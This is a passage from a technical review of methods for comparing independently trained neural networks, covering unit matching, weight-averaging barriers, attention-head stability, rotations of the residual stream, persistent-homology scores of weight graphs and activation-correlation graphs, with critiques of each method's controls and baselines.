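In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked how far such a matching can go. They trained four copies of an image classifier based on AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The copies' accuracies were all between 58.6% and 58.9%. For each layer, they correlated every channel in one network with every channel in the same layer of another, over the whole validation set. The table shows how many channels in the first network had no match in the second with a correlation above 0.5.

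| Convolutional layer | Channels | Share without a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Some channels had nearly perfect counterparts, while others in the same layer had a best correlation of only about 0.3. Measuring mutual information instead of correlation gave similar results. Semi-matching and one-to-one matching agreed for most channels, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that the networks may use different numbers of channels to represent the same thing. If one network uses six channels for human faces and the other uses five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated channel.

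Li and colleagues tried to predict each channel in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, predicting a channel took 4.7 channels in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In layers three to five, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. They could not tell whether the networks had learned different features there or the fitting had failed.

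Their other approach, spectral clustering, matches groups of channels in one network to groups in the other. They put the channels of both networks into a single graph, with an edge between any two channels whose correlation was above a threshold, whether or not they belonged to the same network. If $W$ holds the edge weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each node's total edge weight, the method computes the eigenvectors of $D - W$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Nodes in the same tightly connected group have similar values in these eigenvectors, so the values can serve as coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm then groups nearby nodes. One resulting cluster had four channels from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects. Some clusters contained channels from only one network.

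Li and colleagues concluded that networks reliably learn some features but not others, and that small groups of units often represent the same information even when no individual units correspond. Their evidence comes from four networks of one architecture. They had no baseline for chance, although the best of 384 candidates will correlate somewhat with a given channel by luck.

### Git Re-Basin

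Two units with a high correlation respond to the same inputs, but the later layers may use them differently. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, looked at both incoming and outgoing weights. Leaving out biases, their weight-matching method searches for the reorderings $P_\ell$ of the second network's hidden layers that maximize

$$\sum_\ell \left\langle W_\ell^{(A)},\; P_\ell W_\ell^{(B)} P_{\ell-1}^\top \right\rangle,$$

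where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In effect, the method lays one weight graph on top of the other so that strong edges fall on strong edges of the same sign. The inputs and outputs keep their order.

The best order for the units in one layer depends on the order in neighbouring layers, and Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the matching problem is NP-hard for networks with more than one hidden layer. Their algorithm approximates the solution by solving one layer at a time as an assignment problem, with the other layers held fixed, until nothing changes. In a handful of trials with a reordered copy of a network, it recovered the exact order in three or four passes. It needs no data and took 33 seconds on ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. They also matched units by their activations, which gave similar results but took much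 longer.

One way to test a matching is to average the weights of the two networks. The toy network from the first section shows how this exposes a wrong matching. Its two units have incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 3, respectively. If we average it with a copy whose units are swapped, both units get an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2. The averaged network is still correct for positive inputs, but it outputs 0 for every negative input. If we match the units before averaging, the weights stay the same.

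With trained networks, one tries every blend of the two and looks at the worst. The loss barrier is

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A+\lambda\Theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\Theta_B)\big),$$

where $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ are the two sets of weights, the second after reordering, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Ainsworth and colleagues brought the barrier down to zero for networks trained on MNIST and for very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they cut it by 67%. Matching failed for narrow networks, for networks early in training, and for an architecture called ConvNeXt, which has few reorderings to choose from.

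A failure of this kind does not show that two networks compute different functions, or even that no good matching exists. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ reorderings, and the algorithm may have missed the right one. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two tiny networks for which none of the four possible orderings of the units removes the barrier. Each network has to recognize points with $x_1<0$ and $x_2>0$. One tests $x_2$ in its first layer and $x_1$ in its second, while the other tests them in the opposite order. Multiplying out the weights shows that both networks nevertheless give exactly the same output, $-\max(x_1,0)-\max(-x_2,0)$, for every point in the square that the data come from.

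A zero barrier shows that two networks can be merged, but not that their matched units do the same jobs. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) trained ResNets of increasing width and measured both the barrier and how strongly the matched units' activations were correlated. The barrier fell with width, but the correlation hardly changed, and in all but the narrowest networks it was lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones. The barrier also fell with width when they did not match the units at all, and averaging a trained network with a random one did less damage at greater widths. Wide networks tolerate noise well, so one can keep working after averaging even when the other contributes little but noise.

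### Shared neurons in language models

Later work on language models controlled more carefully for chance correlations. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) measures how strongly neurons correlate across five GPT-2 models with different seeds, then subtracts the best correlation each neuron reaches when the other model's layer is randomly rotated. The rotation mixes the layer's neurons together, so if individual neurons had no special status, it would not change the best correlation. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), counts a neuron as universal if its correlation exceeds this baseline by more than 0.5.

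Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used a stricter rule, under which two neurons match only if each is the other's best match. They ran about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through pairs of language models from different families, ranging from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A 50-fold increase in neurons, from 40,000 to 2 million, therefore multiplies the number of shared neurons by only about 7 to 15, and their share of the total falls by more than two thirds. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend. The shared neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest continued to respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

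So large models have more neurons in common than small ones, but a one-to-one comparison covers less and less of each model.

### How stable attention heads are

Researchers who study circuits in language models often attribute specific functions to particular attention heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model again with a different seed produces the same heads. They trained 24 small configurations with 50 seeds each, covering every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, the Adam or AdamW optimizer, and the presence or absence of MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary neurons between attention layers). They also trained GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, using 5 seeds for each optimizer. The 1,210 models ranged from 7 million to 124 million parameters. The small models trained on 2 billion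 tokens of web text and GPT-2-small on 9 billion.

For every token in a prompt, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. The resulting table of weights is easy to compare between models, because its rows and columns stand for the same tokens in both. It also stays the same if one changes a head's query and key matrices in ways that cancel out. Bali and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between two heads' tables and averaged it over 100 prompts. For each head in one model, the anchor, they found the most similar head in the same layer of another model, and then averaged these best scores over all the other seeds:

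$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\ne m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\cos\big(A_h^{m}(p),A_{h'}^{n}(p)\big).$$

Here $m$ is the anchor, $n$ runs over the other $N-1$ models, $h'$ over the heads in the same layer of model $n$, $\mathcal P$ is the set of prompts, and $A_h^m(p)$ is the table for head $h$. This is a semi-matching, so several heads can have the same partner.

The first and last layers were the most stable. In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLP blocks, trained with Adam, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In all the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores slightly but did not change the pattern. The best match for most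 heads was still in the same layer, though less consistently in the middle layers.

Part of this pattern may come from how the score works. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the same layer resemble one another in early and late layers but are more distinct in middle layers. When all the heads in a layer are alike, any of them makes a good match, so a score near 1 doesn't show that each head has its own counterpart. Requiring a one-to-one matching would not fully solve this, because interchangeable heads score well however they are paired.

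They report several things that go with stability or change it:

- **Weight decay.** AdamW, which applies weight decay, made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks. It made little difference in shallow models with MLP blocks. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, hardly changed.
- **Size of the query weights.** Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 architectures with more than two layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. In a two-layer model a correlation between layers is always 1 or −1, so those results carry no information.
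- **Prompt length.** Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words.

The weight-decay result fits the linear theory of Braun and colleagues, in which keeping the weights small narrows the range of possible hidden layers. The effect of prompt length comes at least partly from how the score is calculated. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head's attention matrix has the same first row. In a two-token prompt, even two heads whose second rows don't overlap at all have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Longer prompts add more rows that can differ, so the similarity can be lower.

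Unstable heads can still be important. Bali and colleagues switched off each head in turn and measured how much the perplexity rose. In later layers, less stable heads tended to matter more than more stable heads in the same layer, but the correlations within layers were small and noisy.

In a transformer, every layer reads from a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Measured by CKA, the residual streams of models trained from different seeds were consistently more alike than the models' heads were. The two scores are on different scales, so the size of that gap means little. CKA also ignores rotations, so two residual streams could score 1 without having a single unit in common.

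### The same features up to a rotation

A rotation mixes all the units of a layer while keeping every distance between inputs the same. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated units $u_1$ and $u_2$ with equal variance, and another has $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$. The two pairs contain the same information, but every correlation between a unit in one network and a unit in the other is about 0.71 in absolute value. With 512 such units and a random rotation, the typical correlation is about 0.04 in absolute value. One-to-one matching would find almost nothing in common between the two layers, even though they differ only by a rotation.

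In most layers, adjusting the neighbouring weights can't compensate for a rotation, because a ReLU acts on each unit separately. Brown and colleagues randomly rotated the layers of a trained image classifier and retrained the layers that came after. The error remained about as high as if the rotated layers had never been trained. The residual stream can be rotated because layers only add to it. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites an earlier proof that rotating the whole stream leaves the network's function unchanged if the neighbouring weights are adjusted to match.

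McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, claims that independently trained transformers differ by such a rotation, and that the rotation is effectively random. The evidence comes from two kinds of model: a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets are properly nested, and Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, in nine versions trained from different seeds.

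McCann ran the same text through two models and used orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation that brings one model's activations closest to the other's. McCann tested the rotation with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a dictionary of features. Without the rotation, an autoencoder trained on the model from one seed failed on models from other seeds, and at most places in Pythia its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. With the rotation, its reconstructions explained 85% to 99% of the variance in Pythia and about 98% in the bracket model.

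The rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is 32.00. Even the nearest reordering of units was 29.6 away, as expected by chance. If this is right, one-to-one matching is unsuitable for the residual stream.

The reconstruction result is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. In the bracket model, the autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise that had the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that aligns the overall shape of two sets of activations could therefore produce much of the improvement, even if the features don't match.

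A more direct test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. In most places in the model, however, fewer than half of the features reached a correlation of 0.5. McCann acknowledges that a rotation does not explain all of the difference between the models.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the claim. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed, the feature directions in their dictionaries matched well without any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity above 0.9 at the intermediate layers. A random rotation of the stream should have rotated those directions too. McCann argues that the part of the autoencoder that writes features aligns while the part that reads them does not, but this does not explain why a random rotation would leave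 one part aligned. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random directions and changed little during training.

McCann's claim that the models compute the same function up to a rotation also goes beyond what the activations show. In the bracket model, no combination of rotating, reordering and rescaling made the weights of two seeds agree, and the smallest remaining error was more than 260 times the threshold set in advance. The effects of removing individual components in one seed predicted the effects in another with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69, although the outputs of most pairs were almost identical. McCann did not test any model near the size of current leading ones and names models above 10 billion parameters as the next step.

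Rotations help with merging. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) extended Git Re-Basin to allow rotations and other invertible maps as well as reorderings. They found paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between vision transformers, which reordering alone had not achieved. Brown and colleagues' objection to averaging also applies to these results, so they are better evidence that rotations matter than that rotations explain everything.

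In November 2026, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues directly tested whether the units of the residual stream are arbitrary, in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They compared Pythia-160M with other language models, including a second Pythia-160M with a different seed, on 627 sentences. They paired each unit in one model with its most correlated unit in the other and checked the correlation on held-out sentences. They then repeated this after randomly rotating one model's residual stream. The rotation would make no difference if the units were arbitrary, but the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, and it fell in all 12 comparisons. The two Pythia-160M models had the highest correlation, 0.30, which fell by about the same amount.

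This contradicts the strict version of McCann's claim, since seeds that differed by a uniformly random rotation would show no drop. But the drop is small, and a rotation fitted to the other model raised the correlation above its original level. Matching the residual stream unit by unit therefore finds a real but slight agreement and misses much of what the models share. Unit-by-unit matching is better suited to MLP neurons, because their activation functions prevent free rotation.

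## Comparing the shape of the weight graph

Matching units requires a decision about every unit, and it becomes awkward when two networks differ in width or depth. Summary statistics of the weight graph avoid both problems. *Characterizing and Measuring the Similarity of Neural Networks with Persistent Homology* (Pérez-Fernández, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2021) proposed a score of this kind, meant to rate networks as similar whenever they had learned the same task, whatever their architecture or starting weights. The score uses persistent homology, a method from topology that records how the pieces and holes of a shape appear and vanish as the shape grows step by step.

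### From weights to a persistence diagram

The method applies to fully connected networks. Every unit becomes a node, and every weight becomes an edge from the earlier layer to the later one. Each bias becomes an extra node with an edge to its unit. The graph leaves out the activation functions. If a weight is negative, Pérez-Fernández and colleagues reverse the edge and use the absolute value. They then give each edge of weight $w$ the value

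$$\max\left(1-\frac{|w|}{w_{\max}},\;0.000001\right),$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest absolute weight in the network. Strong edges have values near 0 and weak edges have values near 1. The tiny constant is there because a value of exactly 0 would mean that the edge doesn't exist.

The construction starts with the nodes alone and adds the edges in order of increasing value, so the strongest come first. It tracks components (separate pieces), loops and voids (hollow spaces enclosed by triangles) as the graph grows. Three nodes that all connect to one another count as a filled triangle, and a loop vanishes once triangles fill it. The network's persistence diagram lists the value at which each component, loop or void appears and the value at which it vanishes.

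The toy network from the first section has only four nodes, so we can follow the procedure by hand. Its input connects to unit A with weight 2 and to unit B with weight −1. A connects to the output with weight 1, and B connects to it with weight 3. The largest absolute weight is 3.

| Value | Edges added | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | B–output | 3 | 0 |
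| 0.333 | Input–A | 2 | 0 |
| 0.667 | Input–B and A–output | 1 | 1 |

All four components appear at 0. Three of them vanish by merging with another, at 0.000001, 0.333 and 0.667, and the fourth never vanishes. The loop through all four nodes appears at 0.667 and never vanishes, because there are no triangles to fill it. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues end infinite intervals at 1 and drop any shorter than 0.01, which leaves three components and one loop.

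The diagrams of their real networks had about a million intervals each, too many to compare directly. They therefore turned each diagram into a curve or surface, in three different ways. Two of these start by drawing a tent over every interval from $b$ to $d$:

$$\Lambda(t)=\max\big(0,\;\min(t-b,\;d-t)\big).$$

The silhouette is a weighted average of all the tents. The landscape records the height of the highest tent at each point $t$, then the second highest, and so on. The heat method treats each interval as a point source of heat on a plane and lets the heat spread a little, producing a smooth surface. The distance between two networks is the distance between their curves or surfaces.

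### What the diagram leaves out

In a fully connected network, edges run only between neighbouring layers, so three units can never all connect to one another. The graph therefore has no triangles or voids, and its loops never vanish. Every edge either joins two components or closes a loop. The edges that join components form the maximum spanning tree, the strongest set of edges that connects all the nodes without a loop.

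The diagram therefore contains only the sizes of the weights, sorted into those inside the tree and those outside it. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and ten outputs has 668,672 weights, not counting biases, and only 1,817 of them are in the tree. The diagram has no information about which units the other 99.7% connect.

Reversing the negative edges also has no effect on the diagram. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues reverse them because changing the sign of a weight changes what a network computes. But in their construction, direction only affects which triangles count as filled, and the graph has no triangles. If we change unit A's outgoing weight in the toy network from 1 to −1, the output has the wrong sign for every positive input, but the diagram stays the same.

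The opposite error is also possible, where two networks that compute the same function get different values. Setting unit A's incoming weight to 4 and its outgoing weight to 0.5 leaves the function unchanged, but the components now merge at 0.000001, 0.25 and 0.75, and the loop appears at 0.875. All four edges have new values because each value depends on the largest weight in the network, which has changed.

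The diagram also doesn't label the inputs and outputs, so a classifier and a copy with its "cat" and "dog" outputs swapped are at distance zero.

### The experiment on five datasets

Pérez-Fernández and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10, Reuters news articles in 46 topics, and Wikipedia sentences in seven languages. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a fixed convolutional network first extracted features from the images, and the graph included only the fully connected layers that followed.

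The base network had two layers of 512 units. The experiments varied one thing at a time: the width of the layers (128 to 1,024 units), the number of layers (2 to 10), the number of classes, or the order of the inputs. This gave 19 configurations per dataset. Each was trained from five seeds, and the distances were averaged over the seeds.

The changes in input order served as the control. If one rearranges the pixels of every image in the same way, a fully connected network faces the same problem as before, so a good score should give small distances. On MNIST, the average distances were as follows:

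| What varies | Heat | Silhouette | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of inputs | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Width of layers | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Number of layers | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Number of classes | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The control distances were also small on the other datasets for heat (0.016 to 0.031) and the silhouette (0.039 to 0.082), but not for the landscape. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, reordering the inputs produced larger landscape distances than changing the width or depth. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues judged the landscape unhelpful and recommended heat and the silhouette, partly because these separated the groups of experiments better. They concluded that their method allows networks to be compared "based on the function they approximate".

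The control can't support that conclusion. Reordering the inputs only renames nodes, and the diagram ignores node names by construction, so the control networks are in effect extra seeds of one architecture with the same data and training settings. Their weights should therefore have similar sizes. Two untrained networks would probably be close as well, because hundreds of thousands of random weights from one distribution always give nearly the same list of sizes. A comparison with untrained networks or shuffled weights would have settled the question, but Pérez-Fernández and colleagues reported neither.

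The other rows of the table are evidence against the conclusion. Networks of different widths all learned to recognize the same ten digits, but their average heat distance was about 18 times the control distance. It was also larger than the distance between networks that had learned different numbers of digits, and the same order held on all five datasets. The silhouette reversed the order on every dataset except CIFAR-10. So whether a change of task matters more than a change of width depends on how one turns the diagram into a curve or surface.

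They also compared the control networks across datasets, and the silhouette distances formed a clear block for each dataset. But the networks for different datasets differ in size. They have ten outputs for MNIST, 46 for the news articles and seven for the languages, and the number of inputs also varies. A score that only counted weights could produce similar blocks.

The baseline was to subtract one network's adjacency matrix from the other's and measure the difference with two standard matrix norms. The control networks looked very different from one another under these norms. This is a weak baseline, since any method that ignores the order of the hidden units should beat it. A histogram of absolute weights would have been a harder test, because it also ignores the order and contains nearly all the information in the diagram.

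### Neural persistence and the variance of the weights

A closely related measure has had more thorough testing. Neural persistence, which Rieck and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a measure of a single network's complexity, and they used it to decide when to stop training without a validation set. It treats each layer as a separate bipartite graph, with the units that send on one side and the units that receive on the other. After dividing all absolute weights by the largest one in the network, one finds the maximum spanning tree of each layer and computes

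$$\mathrm{NP}=\Big(1+\sum_{w\in\text{tree}}(1-w)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The terms $1-w$ are the values at which components merge in the previous method. One then divides by the largest possible value for a matrix of that size and averages over the layers.

Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, investigated what this number measures. They trained networks with two to four layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, which includes handwritten letters. For each dataset, they trained 20 networks with each of 24 combinations of depth, width and activation function. They then randomly shuffled the weights within each matrix, which preserves their mean and variance but destroys any pattern in where the large weights are.

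In every layer except the first, shuffling mostly changed neural persistence by less than 0.02, about as much as it varies between seeds, and statistical tests could not distinguish the shuffled layers from the trained ones. In the first layer, which connects to the input, the tests found a difference in 60 of 72 cases. Some pixels matter much more than others, so large weights are concentrated around those pixels.

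Because the pattern is irrelevant in most layers, neural persistence there depends mainly on the spread of the weights. Girrbach and colleagues found that neural persistence was roughly linear in the logarithm of the weights' variance. For linear classifiers, which have only one layer of weights, the relationship was almost perfectly linear within each dataset, with an $R^2$ of about 99%. Using the variance instead of neural persistence to decide when to stop training gave similar results, with two more epochs (passes through the training data) on average and slightly higher test accuracy.

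Given these results, a trained network and a copy with its later layers shuffled would probably get very similar persistence diagrams under the method of Pérez-Fernández and colleagues, even though the copy would be useless. Shuffling the weights within each layer can change the loops in a diagram only by moving a few weights into or out of the tree, at most 0.3% in the example above. The components depend on a spanning tree much like the one that Girrbach and colleagues tested.

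Girrbach and colleagues also showed that dividing the score by its largest possible value does not make matrices of different sizes comparable. When they drew weights from the same distribution and increased the matrix size, the normalized score fell. A unit with more edges is more likely to have a very strong one, and strong edges lower the score. Differences in score between networks of different widths may therefore be due to matrix size alone.

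Deep graph persistence, the proposed replacement, first standardizes the weights of each layer. For each pair of an input and an output, it then finds the weakest edge on every path between them and keeps the largest of these values. The spanning tree for the resulting table of inputs and outputs gives the score. The new score no longer depends on variance, but it was no better than the old one for deciding when to stop training.

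### Node strength

A simpler statistic is the strength of a node, which is the sum of the weights on all its incoming and outgoing edges. In the toy network, unit A has strength 2 + 1 = 3 and unit B has strength −1 + 3 = 2. In *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2021) computed the distribution of strengths in each layer and its standard deviation, which they call layer fluctuation. They trained hundreds to thousands of networks on MNIST and sorted them by test accuracy into ten groups of at least 50 networks each.

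The distributions of individual weights looked much the same in accurate and inaccurate networks. The strengths were more informative, since their distribution generally widened as accuracy rose. But among fully connected networks that started with large weights, the most accurate group had a narrower spread. The accuracy groups also came partly from stopping training early, so the less accurate networks had often trained for less time. If strengths spread out during training regardless of what a network learns, that would produce the same trend.

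A later paper, *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2022), calculates how much strengths vary without any training. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the strength of a unit with $I$ incoming and $J$ outgoing edges has variance $(I+J)\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and 512 outgoing edges, the standard deviation is 1.8 for a first-layer unit that reads the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and 3.0 for one that reads the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. The paper reports that strengths distinguish networks trained on the two datasets, but the difference in input size alone would distinguish them, and the two groups also started with different variances.

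Like the persistence diagram, strength changes under rescaling. Unit A's strength rises from 3 to 4.5 if its weights become 4 and 0.5. A unit with weights of 5 and −5 has strength 0 even if the network depends on it. It is therefore unsurprising that La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory*, found no correlation between a unit's strength and its activation on real inputs. They recommend adding measures that take the data into account. One such measure, the weighted input to the units, distinguished trained from untrained recurrent networks, which read an image piece by piece. This input was concentrated on the central part of the image only after training.

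### The wiring of sparse networks

In a sparse network, most possible connections are missing, so two networks with the same architecture can be wired differently. *Topological Insights into Sparse Neural Networks* (Liu, Van der Lee and colleagues, 2020) compares wirings while ignoring the weights. For each hidden unit, it lists the units that feed into it. The distance between two units is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap of their lists.

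The method finds the best one-to-one matching between the first hidden layers of the two networks, reorders the second network to agree with it, and moves on to the next layer. The average distance between matched units is 0 for identical wiring and 1 for wiring with nothing in common. Unlike a persistence diagram, this method keeps the identity of the inputs, so connecting to a different pixel counts as a difference. Because it fixes the matching for each layer before moving to the next, it can miss a better overall matching and overstate the distance.

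Liu and colleagues made ten networks for Fashion-MNIST, each with 0.6% of the possible connections. They changed 1% of the connections from each network to the next, so the largest distance between any two before training was about 0.2. During training, an algorithm removed the weakest fifth of the connections after every pass through the data and added the same number at random. By the end, the distances had grown to about 0.6, but the test accuracies were all between 87.3% and 88.0%. On CIFAR-10, ten networks from different random seeds were wired very differently both before and after training, and their accuracies ranged only from 64.9% to 65.6%.

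The random new connections would make the wirings diverge even if those connections did nothing for the task. To check whether the wiring had adapted, Liu and colleagues saved it at intervals during training, gave each saved wiring new random weights and trained it again. Wirings from later in training reached higher accuracy, so they had become better suited to the task. Together, the experiments show that many different wirings can perform about equally well, so a large wiring distance is poor evidence that two networks do different things. However, Liu and colleagues compared only the networks' accuracies, not their individual predictions.

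### Shuffled networks as controls

Girrbach and colleagues' shuffling test randomizes everything about the weights' positions at once. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) used a finer set of shuffles, each of which preserves some properties of the weight graph and randomizes the rest. They also measured the accuracy of every shuffled network, which shows which properties the network's function depends on.

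Their networks had one hidden layer of 64 units and learned to tell two classes apart. On MNIST, the easy task was 0 against 7 and the hard one was 7 against 9. They trained 100 networks for each task and applied seven shuffles without any retraining. Three of the shuffles show the logic:

| What the shuffle preserves | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Overall share of positive edges | Chance |
| Number of positive and negative edges at each unit | Chance |
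| The same numbers, and which edges are positive or negative | High on the easy task, lower on the hard one |

On easy tasks, a network can still work after its weights swap sizes, as long as each connection keeps its sign. The sizes matter more on hard tasks. When Jankowski and colleagues replaced every weight with +1 or −1, accuracy at telling 7s from 9s fell almost to chance, but recovered sharply once they also removed enough of the originally weakest edges.

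One could test any similarity score for weight graphs by shuffling a trained network's weights until its accuracy is at chance, then comparing two distances: from the original network to the shuffled copy, and from the original to a network trained from a different seed. If the shuffled copy is just as close as the second trained network, the score reflects whatever the shuffle preserved. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones of the same size is also useful, but training changes the spread of the weights, so a score could distinguish trained from untrained networks by measuring variance alone.

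Checking the copy's accuracy is important because a shuffle doesn't always break a network. Jankowski and colleagues also shuffled single layers of DistilBERT, a language model with about 65 million parameters, after it had been further trained to find names in text. The model still performed reasonably well even after the shuffle that preserves only the share of positive edges, probably because residual connections carry information around the shuffled layer.

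We know without running the test that randomizing the signs of the weights, while keeping the size of every weight in place, does not change the persistence diagram. But in Jankowski and colleagues' networks, rearranging the signs was enough to reduce accuracy to chance.

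## Comparing graphs of neurons that are active together

A weight graph doesn't depend on the data the network receives. *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks* (Songdechakraiwut and Wu, 2025) instead builds a graph from the network's activity, using a method from brain research. Neuroscientists record many brain regions over time and connect those whose activity rises and falls together. They call the resulting graph a functional connectome.

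For an artificial network, one runs $N$ inputs through it and records every hidden unit's activation, so that each unit has a list of $N$ numbers. The edge between units $j$ and $k$ is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between their lists:

$$G_{jk}=\left|\frac{\sum_i (a_{ij}-\bar a_j)(a_{ik}-\bar a_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_{ij}-\bar a_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_{ik}-\bar a_k)^2}}\right|,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $j$ for input $i$ and $\bar a_j$ is its average. In the toy network from the first section, the inputs −1, 0 and 1 give unit A the activations 0, 0 and 2, and unit B the activations 1, 0 and 0. Their correlation is −0.5, so the edge between them is 0.5. Every pair of units has an edge, including units in the same layer, which have no weight between them.

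### Tree edges and loop edges

Suppose four units a, b, c and d have edges with weights ab 0.9, bc 0.8, ac 0.7, cd 0.5, ad 0.3 and bd 0.2. We remove the edges one at a time, starting with the weakest.

| Edge removed | Weight | Components left | Independent loops left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 | 3 |
| bd | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| ad | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| cd | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| ac | 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| bc | 0.8 | 3 | 0 |
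| ab | 0.9 | 4 | 0 |

Each removal either splits a component or breaks a loop. The edges whose removal splits a component (ab, bc and cd) form the maximum spanning tree, and removing the other three breaks loops. The graph therefore reduces to two sorted lists of edge weights, (0.5, 0.8, 0.9) for the tree and (0.2, 0.3, 0.7) for the loops. With $M$ units, the first list has $M-1$ entries and the second has $(M-1)(M-2)/2$.

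The method compares two networks by pairing the entries of their lists in order. If a second network has the lists (0.4, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the squared differences add up to 0.04, and the distance is the square root of that, 0.2. No other pairing gives a smaller total, so this is the exact Wasserstein distance, the least movement that turns one pair of lists into the other. The method doesn't need to match the units first, but both networks must have the same number of units.

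The calculation is fast because it only requires finding the tree and sorting. Ordinary persistent homology also checks which triangles fill which loops, which soon becomes too slow in a graph where every pair of nodes has an edge. Songdechakraiwut and Wu report that their method compares graphs with thousands of nodes and millions of edges in about a second on a laptop processor, while the usual distances are limited to graphs with a few hundred nodes.

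However, the lists don't record which units the edges connect. If ad and cd swap weights in the example, d is most strongly connected to a instead of c, but both lists stay the same and the distance is 0.

### Separating networks by how they were trained

Songdechakraiwut and Wu trained 80 networks for each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Twenty had no regularization (measures against overfitting). The others used dropout (switching off random units during training), batch normalization (standardizing each unit's activations within a batch) or an $L^2$ penalty on large weights. The average test accuracy on the three datasets was 0.98, 0.89 and 0.76 respectively, regardless of method.

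They built each graph from images withheld from training, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the 80 graphs into four clusters without giving it the training methods. They scored the result by purity, the share of graphs that belong to the most common type in their cluster. They also ran the algorithm on each method paired with the unregularized networks.

| Comparison | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
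|---|---|---|---|
| All four, sorted lists | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| All four, best other topological distance | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| All four, edge by edge | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Batch normalization or none, sorted lists | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dropout or none, sorted lists | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| $L^2$ or none, sorted lists | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The edge-by-edge comparison was bound to do badly because it didn't match the units first. A single sorted list of all the correlations would have been a harder baseline to beat. The MNIST networks had 192 hidden units, so the tree contains only 191 of the 18,336 edges, and the two lists together are little more than a histogram of the correlations.

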